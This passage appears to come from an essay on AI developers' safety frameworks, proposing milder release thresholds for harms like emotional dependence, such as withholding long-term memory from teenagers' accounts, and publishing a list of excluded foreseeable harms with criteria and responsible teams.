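A developer could keep its framework narrow and still set thresholds with milder consequences for these harms. If a model scored badly on emotional dependence, for example, the company could release it but withhold long-term memory from teenagers' accounts until the score improved. It could also publish a list of the foreseeable harms left out of the framework, with the criterion each one failed to meet and the team responsible for it. Plaintiffs could cite that list as evidence that the company knew about the harms, but OpenAI has already published such evidence about emotional dependence.
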